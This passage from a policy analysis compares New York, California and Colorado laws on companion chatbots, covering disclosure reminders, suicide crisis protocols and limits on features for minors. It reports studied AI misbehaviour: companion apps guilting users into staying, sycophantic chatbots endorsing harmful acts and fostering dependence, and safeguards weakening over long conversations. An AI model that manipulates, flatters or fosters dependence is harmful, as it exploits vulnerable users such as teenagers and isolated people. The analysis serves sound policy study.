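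The answers are much less certain if users take breaks. Davis Polk (2025) points out that New York's law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins. Suppose the adult in New York stops for half an hour at 2:30 p.m. and again at 5:30 p.m. If each break ends the interaction, none lasts three hours, so no reminder is due. The operator has already given the day's opening notice, so the user would see one notice in six hours of chatting instead of three. If the breaks don't end the interaction, the reminders are still due.

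California's SB 243 has the same ambiguity in its rule for minors, which refers to "continuing companion chatbot interactions." Neither law specifies what happens when a user leaves the app open without typing or switches from one artificial character to another.

Colorado's draft regulations define a continuous interaction as a sequence of exchanges that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity", and they allow it to run across several threads or chatbot profiles. A half-hour break would probably count as a temporary pause, and changing characters would not start a new interaction. An overnight break is harder to classify. A conversation that runs past midnight is also difficult, because the user's next message might count as the first interaction of a new calendar day and require another opening notice.

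An operator that wants one design for all three states could keep a notice permanently on screen and show a separate one at the start and every three hours. If it timed the reminders by the clock rather than by the conversation, it would not need to decide what counts as a pause. It would also need to remind minors in California to take a break and, later, give them the more frequent notices under Adam's Law.

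### Does telling people help?

In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores, a supporter of New York's law, argued that a reminder interrupts the process by which people become emotionally attached to something they know is AI. This can work only if the reminder makes users more aware that the companion is artificial, and if that awareness weakens their attachment.

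There is good evidence that disclosure changes how people behave when they would otherwise have believed they were dealing with a human. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019) reports a field experiment in which either a chatbot or a human worker made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers. When the chatbot said it was a chatbot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

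Labeling a reply as human or AI also changes how people experience emotional support. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies to participants' emotional situations, and the researchers labeled them as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants rated the replies labeled as human as more empathic and supportive, and those replies produced more positive feelings.

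Both results support an opening notice for people who might be misled, which is roughly the situation California's rule for adults covers. They are much weaker evidence for repeated reminders. The experiments changed what people believed about who was talking to them, but someone who has downloaded a companion app usually already knows it is a chatbot. A reminder can only bring that back to mind, which might have a far smaller effect than learning it for the first time.

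Sewell Setzer's case gives reason to doubt that disclaimers keep users from becoming attached to chatbots. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Character.AI displayed a message above his chats stating that everything its characters said was made up. He became deeply attached even with that message constantly in view, and Colorado plans to require a constant disclaimer for minors. One case cannot show that such notices never work, and nobody knows how he would have behaved without the message.

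Some researchers think reminders could do harm. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that people who seek out a companion chatbot already know what it is, and that some confide in it because it isn't a person who might judge them. Reminding isolated people that their main source of support is not human could make them feel more alone. The argument is based on related research rather than a trial of reminders, so it shows that the harm is plausible but not how common it would be.

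Bores partly answers this objection by accepting that users know they are talking to AI. He could also argue that some discomfort is desirable if it leads a user to put the phone down and call a friend. That seems plausible for a teenager with friends to call, but less so for someone who has nobody. SB 243's break reminder may be better in this respect because it gives the user something to do, although it doesn't provide company either.

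The missing evidence is a randomized trial in which some people who already use companion chatbots see the reminders and others don't. It would need to last for weeks and measure loneliness, time spent with the chatbot and contact with other people. Such a trial is feasible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation and followed them for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and socialize less, but the study did not vary whether users saw reminders.

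None of these studies supports choosing three hours over one, either. A person who talks to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes every night could become attached over several months without reaching a three-hour reminder. That person would still see the opening notice each day in New York and Colorado, but an adult in California might see only the warning about minors.

The laws may produce a little evidence. For voice products, Colorado's draft would have the state consider whether an operator tested users' understanding that they were talking to AI, and whether the notice "supports safer decision-making". Adam's Law requires operators to test their interfaces with children and parents by January 1, 2028, then every two years. Those tests only have to establish whether people can find and use the safety features, so an operator could pass them even if children read its notice but didn't act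 on it.

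## What must an operator do when a user talks about suicide?

New York, California and Colorado all require operators to have a crisis protocol covering adults as well as minors. Colorado also requires a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of risk. California will add stronger duties toward children in July 2027, including one that may involve alerting a parent.

| Step | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | Colorado, from January 1, 2027 |
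|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | "Reasonable efforts" | Implied by the duty to refer | Implied by the duty to respond |
| Refer | 988, a crisis text line or another appropriate service | Crisis service providers, including a hotline or text line | A crisis service provider |
| Escalate | No specific duty | No specific duty; Adam's Law adds one for children | Procedures for repeated or severe signs |
| Publish | No duty | Operator posts details of its protocol on its website | State posts information from operators' reports |
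| Report | No duty | Yearly to the Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 1, 2027 | Yearly to the attorney general, from July 1, 2027 |

### Detecting the danger and referring the user

New York prohibits operators from providing an AI companion without a protocol for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, including by giving the user a referral (section 1701 of Article 47, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines self-harm to include intentional self-injury without any intent to die. An operator must therefore give a referral to a user who writes about cutting themselves, even if they never mention suicide.

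The word "reasonable" protects an operator that has a sound system but misses an ambiguous message. It probably doesn't protect one that searches only for the word "suicide", since many people in danger never use that word. The statute sets no accuracy standard, so a court would have to decide how accurate the detection must be.

California's SB 243 also makes the protocol a condition of running the chatbot, but its protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and the referral is one part of that. If a chatbot gave a user the hotline number and then helped them plan a suicide, its operator would have trouble defending its protocol in California. New York's text doesn't mention the chatbot's own output, though the attorney general could argue that such a reply fails to "address" what the user said.

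SB 243 doesn't limit the duty to reasonable efforts, so an injured user might argue that a single missed message breaks the law. The operator would answer that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to succeed every time. The operator's reading seems better for an isolated miss but is much weaker if the system fails routinely.

None of these laws requires the chatbot to end the conversation. Hanson notes in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that none of the recent state laws sets a threshold for doing so. Ending the conversation could do harm, because a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel rejected. John Torous, a psychiatrist quoted by Hepburn, said that chatbots usually tell a suicidal user, in effect, to go somewhere else.

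New York and California require only a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. A referral can be a phone number on the screen or a direct connection to a counselor, and a phone number leaves much more for the user to do. An interview in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that chatbot companies should help fund services like 988 so that people there can take direct handoffs.

### Escalation in Colorado

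Colorado's act requires procedures for escalating "repeated or severe crisis indicators". Tobey and colleagues found similar requirements in Georgia and Oregon. Oregon's law is more specific. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the operator must use clinical best practices to decide what more the chatbot does.

The Colorado act does not specify what escalation involves. It could mean a more prominent hotline notice, a review by an employee or a call to emergency services. FPF's *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189) and Chatbot Safety* (2026) asked the attorney general to clarify this part of the act. It also warned against rules implying that an operator can know for certain whether a user is suicidal.

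The Colorado Department of Law's draft regulations of August 2026 define signs as repeated if they recur throughout a user's interactions with the service, and as severe if an "evidence-based method" shows a heightened risk. The draft's examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, which clinicians use to question patients.

A chatbot could ask the user those questions directly. An operator might prefer software that estimates risk from what the user has already written, since this doesn't interrupt the conversation. But evidence that a questionnaire works in a clinic does not show that software can estimate risk equally well from an ordinary chat.

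The draft suggests that operators tell the state when they involve a human reviewer, when they contact emergency services or the police, and what safeguards govern that decision. It doesn't prescribe a response once an operator has found a severe risk. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it on April 20, barred operators from using a law enforcement agency as the crisis service to which they refer users, but it did not clearly stop an operator from calling the police itself as part of an escalation.

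### What Adam's Law adds for children

From July 1, 2027, an operator that allows children to use its companion chatbot in California must have a documented crisis response protocol for them. According to the text on GovBuddy, this must include timely support within the service and a clear referral to a crisis service. The operator has a further duty if it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. It must then do at least one of the following:

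- notify a parent as soon as practicable, if the parent's account is linked to the child's and the notice does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child
- give the child streamlined access to 988 or an equivalent helpline, for example through a direct connection on the child's device

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself tonight. If her account is linked to her mother's, the operator may alert the mother, connect the girl to 988 or do both. If no parent's account is linked, the operator can comply only by connecting her to 988. The law therefore never requires an operator to alert a parent at this stage.

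An operator that alerts a parent must tell the child. It must also tell children with linked accounts in advance, in language suited to their age, that a parent may receive such an alert.

Adam's Law doesn't define a credible and imminent threat, and the duty depends on whether the operator determines that there is one. An operator with a very high threshold would seldom have to act. The PAUSE Act, a separate California proposal, has a lower threshold. According to the California Assembly's analysis of that bill, operators would have to respond to "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others, even if the user was not in imminent danger.

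Adam's Law also requires an operator to keep records once it has given notice under the rule on imminent threats, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" conversations with the chatbot. For at least three years, the operator must preserve any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm, in a form that can be exported, and may not delete the child's account. A family or a court could use these records to see what the chatbot told the child.

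This rule appears to have a gap. An operator that responds to a threat only by connecting the child to 988 has arguably not given "notice", so the duty to preserve the conversation might not begin unless the operator later learns of a death or serious injury. The operator could then keep one conversation for three years but delete a similar one on its ordinary schedule.

The rule on notifying parents is stricter after an injury. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent "if practicable", unless it has already done so. This applies whether or not the accounts are linked, and the text doesn't repeat the exception for a notice that would put the child at risk. A teenager who survived a suicide attempt and lives with a violent parent might need that exception as much as one who has not yet been hurt.

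### What operators publish and report

SB 243 requires an operator to post details of its protocol on its website. Anthropic's published protocol, for example, describes using evidence-based methods to evaluate how specific and imminent a suicide risk is. A parent may find it hard to judge from such a description whether the system works.

Article 47 does not require operators to publish their protocols or file reports. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) lists the article's five sections, which cover definitions, the protocol, notifications, enforcement and severability. New York's attorney general would have to learn about a weak protocol in some other way, such as from a complaint.

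California's reports go to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which is part of the state's public health department. Under the California Legislature's text, each report must contain:

- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for prohibiting the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions

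The report may contain nothing else and may not identify any user. The office must post data from it online. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but SB 243 doesn't define "evidence-based".

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because California doesn't ask companies for the number of users or conversations. If one company reports 200,000 referrals and another reports 2,000, the first may have more users, a larger share of users in distress or a detector that goes off too easily.

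Colorado's attorney general may require additional metrics for how well the safeguards work, and the August draft would do so. Operators would have to report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to users whose messages did indicate a risk. They would also have to describe how they find cases the system missed and report the values of the metrics they use. The state could ask for the underlying records, and the operator would have 30 days to produce them.

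An operator could submit its California report in Colorado and add an appendix with whatever is missing. The timing of the first Colorado report needs correction, because under the draft it is due by July 1, 2027 but covers calendar year 2027, which will be only half over. Later reports would cover the preceding year.

### How chatbots respond in practice

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a figure that excludes people who only hint at suicide. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

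Chatbots have generally handled questions about suicide best when the danger is obvious. In a study published in August 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had ranked the questions by risk. FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* reports that all three chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions. The Standard reported that they were inconsistent on less extreme questions whose answers could still hurt someone. The companies have since replaced those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

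Indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts are harder for chatbots to handle. Hanson describes a test in which someone told a chatbot that they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. FPF cites a larger test, published in 2025, in which Tong Li and colleagues gave eight language models 1,308 cases of implied suicidal thoughts. The models had serious difficulty recognizing the risk and giving suitable support.

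Healthier Colorado (2026), which campaigned for the Colorado act, cites a survey in *JAMA Network Open* about young Americans who had asked generative AI for mental health advice. More than 40% of them had never been directed to professional help or crisis resources. Some may not have needed a referral, such as those asking how to calm down before an exam, so the figure doesn't measure how often crisis protocols fail.

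OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade as a conversation continued. It said ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

In test results that Anthropic published in December 2025, its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. An older model, Opus 4.1, scored 97.2% and 56%. The longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. Models released since then may have improved further.

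A regulator that tests only single messages could therefore approve a chatbot that fails the people who depend on it most. Colorado's draft partly addresses this by suggesting that operators describe how they respond to risk that builds up over repeated interactions. New York's and California's laws have no equivalent, although California's requirement to prevent self-harm content applies however long someone has been using the chatbot.

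### False alarms, privacy and parents

Even an accurate detector will produce many false alarms, because few users are suicidal in any given week. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose a detector catches 90% of at-risk users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of a million weekly users are at risk, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about 12% of its alerts would be right.

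How much a mistaken alert matters depends on what follows it. A novelist who sees an unnecessary hotline notice loses a few seconds, so it makes sense to show the notice even on weak evidence. A mistaken call to the police or a parent can do real damage, so an operator should want much stronger evidence before making one. Adam's Law roughly follows this logic. Any child who needs a referral gets one, but a parent is notified only if the threat is credible and imminent.

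Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms before anyone outside the company hears of them, and Hanson suggests that policymakers consider such systems. But strangers would then read some of the most private things people write. With the error rates above and ChatGPT's 800 million users, they would also have to check about nine million flagged users every week. An operator would probably have to reserve human review for the most serious alerts, and even then a reviewer might respond too late.

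Detection raises privacy problems even when nobody reads the conversation. Software that looks for suicidal thoughts must make inferences about the user's mental health, and Hanson points out that Washington's and Connecticut's privacy laws treat such inferences as health data and heavily restrict their use. An operator also has to keep some record of earlier conversations to notice that signs are "repeated", while privacy law generally encourages collecting less data and deleting it sooner.

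An operator can limit what it does with this information, for example by using a risk score only for crisis response and never for advertising or training. FPF suggested that lawmakers may need to specify what data operators can use to detect risk and how long they can keep it. Colorado's draft would turn off a chatbot's memory for minors by default but let the operator keep data for the minimum time needed to meet a safety obligation. California's three-year rule is harder to reconcile with data minimization, because it requires a company to store a child's painful conversations long after the emergency. The justification is that a family might otherwise never find out what happened.

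Parental notification is the most difficult issue. A parent can sit with a child through the night, remove dangerous objects from the house and call a doctor. A hotline can do none of this, and it can help only if the child uses it. In September 2025, OpenAI began offering alerts to parents whose accounts are linked to their child's. It accepted that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent.

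The main objection to notifying parents is that they may be part of the reason a teenager is suicidal. A parent may be hitting them, or the teenager may have told the chatbot that they are gay and are afraid of their family finding out. Adam's Law has an exception for notices that risk serious harm, but the operator has to judge that risk from the conversation alone, so the exception doesn't protect a child who has never mentioned the violence. If the operator is unsure, connecting the child to 988 satisfies the law without informing the parent.

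Children may also stop confiding in a chatbot once they know it could alert their parents. California still requires that they be told, which is fairer to them than a secret alert. Some may open an unlinked account or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Others may talk to a friend or a school counselor instead, which would be better than confiding in the chatbot.

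## What may a chatbot not do with a user under 18?

New York's Article 48 bans a list of chatbot features for minors outright. California's Adam's Law combines a duty to take "reasonable measures" with settings that only a parent can change. Colorado's act mostly requires operators to take preventive measures but also bans some rewards for using a chatbot.

The Colorado column below relies on the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026, which restate much of the act.

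| Subject | New York, Article 48 | California, Adam's Law | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Ban | Reasonable measures against obscene or sexual abuse material | Technically feasible measures |
| Claims to be human | Ban | Reasonable measures | Reasonable measures |
| Personal opinions | Ban | No rule | No rule in the draft |
| Flattery | Ban | Reasonable measures, if the flattery is excessive | No rule in the draft |
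| Memory | Ban on using health or personal matters from earlier sessions | Off unless a parent turns it on; looser from age 16 | Off by default, but the minor can turn it on |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them | None in the draft |
| Push notifications | No rule | Off unless a parent turns them on | No rule in the draft |
| Engagement rewards | No specific rule | No specific rule | Ban on rewards at unpredictable intervals |
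| Advertising | No rule | Limits on targeting | No rule in the draft |

### New York's twelve features

The printed bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists these "unsafe" features:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or an authority figure's role
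- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions
- using health information or personal matters that the user disclosed more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session
- deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature
- any other feature simulating companionship or deceiving minors that the attorney general identifies by regulation
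- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouraging the user to keep secrets, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help
- putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- sexually explicit material

A chatbot may not use personal matters from any previous session, so the 12-hour limit on memory matters only in a session that lasts longer than that. The article doesn't define "session" or "personal to the user".

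This rule also has no exception for safety. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he has been cutting himself, the chatbot may not use that on Wednesday, even to respond more carefully to an ambiguous message. The operator could argue that separate crisis-detection software is not a feature of the companion. Article 48 also leaves the crisis protocol in Article 47 in place, but the text doesn't resolve the conflict.

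The ban on unprompted emotional questions has a similar problem, because it may stop a chatbot from checking on a user who seems upset but hasn't said so. If a girl asks for help with algebra in a tone that would worry a teacher, the chatbot might not be allowed to ask whether she is all right, though it can respond if she writes that she is miserable.

### California's measures and settings

According to the text on GovBuddy, Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against fourteen behaviors. They fall into four groups:

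- Danger to health: encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others; discouraging a child from raising a health or safety concern with a suitable adult; and diagnosing or treating a child, except as a regulated medical device.
- Sexual material: engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with a child, and depicting the child or anyone else in it.
- False intimacy: claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion; simulating romantic interest; claiming a special understanding of the child; encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support; and excessive praise.
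- Pressure: discouraging breaks, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, showing prohibited advertising, and helping a child evade parental controls.

The list doesn't prevent a chatbot from giving children suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

The settings are stricter because an operator must apply them, not just make reasonable efforts to. By default, a chatbot may not carry earlier conversations into new ones or send push notifications, and time limits apply. The two-hour daily limit covers all of one operator's companion chatbots together but not other companies' products, so a child could spend another two hours with a competitor's chatbot.

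California's definition of memory excludes information that a chatbot needs to keep a child safe, so it avoids the problem in New York's rule. It also excludes information that enables user preferences, including in educational settings, so a tutoring chatbot could remember that a pupil prefers worked examples.

The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may let them reopen a stored conversation, provided it doesn't use the conversations to build lasting profiles of them. The text also seems to allow full memory to be on by default for them if the operator has effective controls to stop memory from weakening the safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the general rule that memory is off by default.

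Operators must promote their parental controls, which must let parents block access for a child under 16. They may not use "dark patterns" (designs that substantially undermine a user's choices) in the features and controls the law requires.

The advertising rules let an operator show a child ads based on what she says she wants to buy, but not on what she confides. If a girl says she is looking for running shoes, the operator may show her a labeled shoe advertisement during that session. It may not use her remark that she hates her body to sell her a diet product. It also may not target ads to her based on her activity on other companies' sites, or sell personal information it gathers through the chatbot.

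Any other use of a child's personal information must be necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety, or to comply with the law. An operator might argue that training a new model on children's chats "maintains" its service. Colorado's draft addresses training more directly by turning it off by default for minors.

Adam's Law also requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot that children may use. The operator must evaluate the risks of physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must describe its methods, name the outside experts it consulted and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, explain why. It must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found.

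The operator doesn't need the state's approval before release. An outside auditor will later review the larger companies' work, but for most releases the company decides whether its product is safe enough. The assessment may be most useful as evidence. If a company knew from its own tests that its chatbot encouraged teenagers to stop eating and released it anyway, it would have trouble arguing that its measures were reasonable.

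California's rule against sexual chatbot content for minors may lapse for the first half of 2027. Until Adam's Law amends it, SB 243 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Adam's Law deletes that rule and sets no date for the deletion, so the deletion probably takes effect on January 1, when most new California laws do. The replacement rule starts six months later. Other laws on obscenity and child abuse would still apply during the gap.

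### Colorado's measures and its ban on rewards

Colorado requires "technically feasible" measures to prevent sexual content and "reasonable" measures to prevent responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolate a minor from real-world support. At the committee stage, the second requirement covered romantic or sexual conversations or role-play with a minor, as well as false claims to be human, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee*.

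The act also bans giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with intent to increase engagement. Slot machines work the same way, in that players keep trying because they never know which attempt will pay. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft counts badges, leaderboards, login streaks and extra features unlocked by longer use as rewards. But a badge given after exactly seven days is predictable, so an operator could argue that the ban doesn't cover it.

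Minors have more control over memory in Colorado than in California. Under the draft, a 13-year-old's chatbot starts with memory off, but the act also gives both the child and the parents tools to manage the setting. The draft does not specify whose choice prevails if a parent turns memory off and the child turns it back on.

### A flat ban and a duty of reasonable measures

Suppose a chatbot tells one teenager in 100,000 that it loves her. To prove a violation of Article 48, New York's attorney general would have to show that the operator provided a feature that generated such a statement. The operator's efforts to prevent it would not be a defense, although a court could consider them when setting the penalty. Under a duty of reasonable measures, the state would also have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the statement.

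New York's article bans "design features" that generate certain outputs, so an operator could argue that a rare mistake isn't a feature of its design. The attorney general would reply that the definition covers outputs "at any point" in an interaction. The operator's argument seems plausible for a single flattering sentence but weak if the chatbot flatters its users every day.

Colorado's draft shows how a state could judge a company's measures. Under section 11.3, the department would consider factors including these in deciding whether an operator had taken technically feasible measures against sexual content:

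- whether other companies already use comparable safeguards
- whether commercially available technology could substantially reduce the risk
- whether an alternative would help, including major changes to the service or not releasing it
- whether new technology calls for another look at an earlier decision
- whether the operator tested realistic scenarios involving minors, rechecked after updates and promptly fixed weaknesses
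- whether it monitored the service and acted on users' reports
- whether it has records showing that it tried other measures and found them infeasible

Under Section 11.4, on emotional dependence, the department would consider testing, monitoring, how promptly problems were fixed and whether safeguards survived updates. The tests should check whether a chatbot encourages secrecy, urges a minor to withdraw from parents, presents itself as uniquely able to understand the minor or uses guilt to prolong a chat. They should also check whether it claims to be human or to be in a "minor-adult romantic relationship". That phrase does not cover a chatbot playing a 15-year-old boyfriend, but the list is not exhaustive.

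"Technically feasible" would normally be the stricter standard, because a measure can be feasible but too expensive for a court to consider it a reasonable requirement. The draft reinforces this by treating a decision not to release the chatbot as an alternative, so an operator can't excuse sexual conversations with children just by showing that no available filter stops them.

Some parents distrust both phrases because they believe the wording lets companies decide for themselves what is feasible (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). Lori Schott, whose daughter died by suicide after becoming addicted to social media, called the wording a "get-out-of-jail card". The bill's sponsors had answered during the session that similar language already applies to landlords and companies that hold consumer data.

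The draft answers much, but not all, of the parents' objection. The department would compare a company's safeguards with its competitors' safeguards and with those it could buy. But the factors guide the department without setting a minimum, so a company with thorough records could still persuade the state that a harmful chatbot was the best it could do.

The attorney general issued these rules as an interim draft on October 6, 2026 and held a hearing on October 26, but no final version seems to have appeared by December 5. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations under them. Other business groups also objected to the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance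 Window*. EPIC, a privacy organization, wanted stronger rules.

The interim draft still had a start date of January 1, 2027. Its section numbers seem to have shifted by one, so sections 11.3 and 11.4 may now be 12.3 and 12.4. Their wording may also have changed. The act takes effect on January 1 even if the rules are late.

### One conversation under three laws

Suppose a 15-year-old named Maya opens a general assistant that all three laws cover. The operator knows her age, and nobody has changed the default settings. She asks whether the chatbot thinks she should quit the swim team. She says she feels awful because her best friend is ignoring her, and she asks it to continue last week's conversation about her parents' divorce.

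The chatbot replies that, in its opinion, she should quit. It says it is sad for her and that nobody understands her the way it does. It adds that her parents' divorce must be making everything harder.

| Part of the reply | New York | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its opinion on the swim team | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Its sadness and special understanding | Banned | Violation only if the operator lacked reasonable measures | Special understanding: violation only if the operator lacked reasonable measures; sadness: less clear |
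| Its use of last week's talk | Banned | Breaks the default setting | Breaks the draft's default setting |

In New York, the chatbot could still give Maya reasons for staying and for quitting. It's less clear whether the chatbot could conclude that the reasons for staying are stronger. The ban covers outputs "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions, so an impersonal conclusion would probably be lawful, even if it influenced Maya as much as a personal opinion would.

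The chatbot could also comfort Maya in all three states. It could say that being ignored by a friend hurts, ask what happened and suggest talking to someone she trusts. New York bans unprompted questions about emotions, but Maya brought hers up first. The chatbot could not claim to share her sadness.

The laws differ most on whether a chatbot may use what a minor told it in an earlier conversation. Suppose Maya, who is 16, told a chatbot about her parents' divorce last week. In Colorado, she could turn on the chatbot's memory herself. In California, a parent with a linked account would have to turn it on, though at 16 she could reopen the old conversation if the operator offered that option. In New York, neither she nor her parents could permit the chatbot to use what she had said about the divorce.

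The reply's comforting words would probably break California's and Colorado's laws if they were typical of how the chatbot talks to teenagers, but probably not if they were a one-off failure in a well-tested product.

### Why California legislated twice

In September 2025, the California legislature sent Governor Newsom two bills on children and chatbots, SB 243 and AB 1064 (Bloomberg Government, *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California*, 2025). Several child safety groups, including Common Sense Media, had by then withdrawn their support for SB 243 because they thought late amendments had weakened it too much. They preferred AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored.

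AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations. This standard was much harder to meet than a requirement to take reasonable measures. Almost any language model can produce a harmful answer if someone tries hard enough, so a cautious company might have had to exclude minors altogether. The governor raised this concern when he vetoed the bill.

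Newsom promised to work on another bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes him as wanting young people to use AI in a way that is "safe, age-appropriate, and in the best interests of children".

Common Sense Media then joined with OpenAI to propose a California ballot measure that would have set comprehensive chatbot rules. Other child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations criticized its content and the process. They argued that the legislature was the better place to write such rules. The sponsors halted the campaign.

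AB 1064 still influenced the law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, both tried to build on its framework. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* records that Senator Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, who wrote the two bills, eventually backed SB 1119 together. Bauer-Kahan had also written AB 1064.

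OpenAI supported Adam's Law while still defending itself against the Raine family's lawsuit, probably in part because the law resembled a framework the company had already accepted. OpenAI had also announced in 2025 that parents with linked accounts could turn off memory, so it had already begun to meet some of the requirements. A large company can find strict rules easier to follow than its smaller competitors do, so OpenAI's support doesn't mean the rules are weak.

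Much of the industry disagreed with OpenAI. In July 2026 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless the legislature removed requirements it considered too prescriptive. The American Innovators Network said the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Oakland Privacy would support the bill only if the legislature strengthened it.

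The final law is looser than the June version in some ways and stricter in others. The committee's summary of the June version described "measures that prevent" the listed behaviors, while the enacted law requires only reasonable measures to prevent them. The June version would also have required deleting conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot retain them. But it would have blocked push notifications only at certain hours, while the final law turns them off entirely by default. The summary doesn't mention simulated romance or encouraging emotional reliance, both of which are on the final list.

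### The evidence on manipulation and dependence

The rules against pressuring users to stay have the best evidence behind them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 real farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps responded to more than a third of them with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

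In follow-up experiments with about 3,300 American adults, replies that used these manipulative tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People often stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, designed for wellness, used none of the tactics, which suggests that companies can avoid them.

All three states address this behavior. New York bans emotional appeals, California's list includes discouraging breaks, and Colorado's draft mentions expressions of guilt and abandonment that keep a minor talking. The experiments measured single conversations with adults, so they don't show how often such tactics lead to lasting dependence in teenagers.

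There is also good evidence for restricting flattery. The committee cites *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026), which found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often, on average, than people did. Even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants also trusted such chatbots more and were more eager to use them again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

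California's rule covers praise that is out of proportion to the context, so it may miss a chatbot that tells a teenager they were right to humiliate a friend but doesn't praise them. New York's term "sycophancy" fits the research better, though the article doesn't define it.

Estimates of dependence are less certain. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The figure depends on OpenAI's own definition of such attachment, and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment or attracted people who were already isolated.

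In the trial by Fang and colleagues, heavier use was associated with emotional dependence as well as loneliness. This gives some support to California's time limits. But the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so dependence could have caused the heavy use. Among heavy users, conversations on impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence than open-ended conversations. If that holds for teenagers, a chatbot that avoids emotional subjects could still be unsafe to use for hours at a time.

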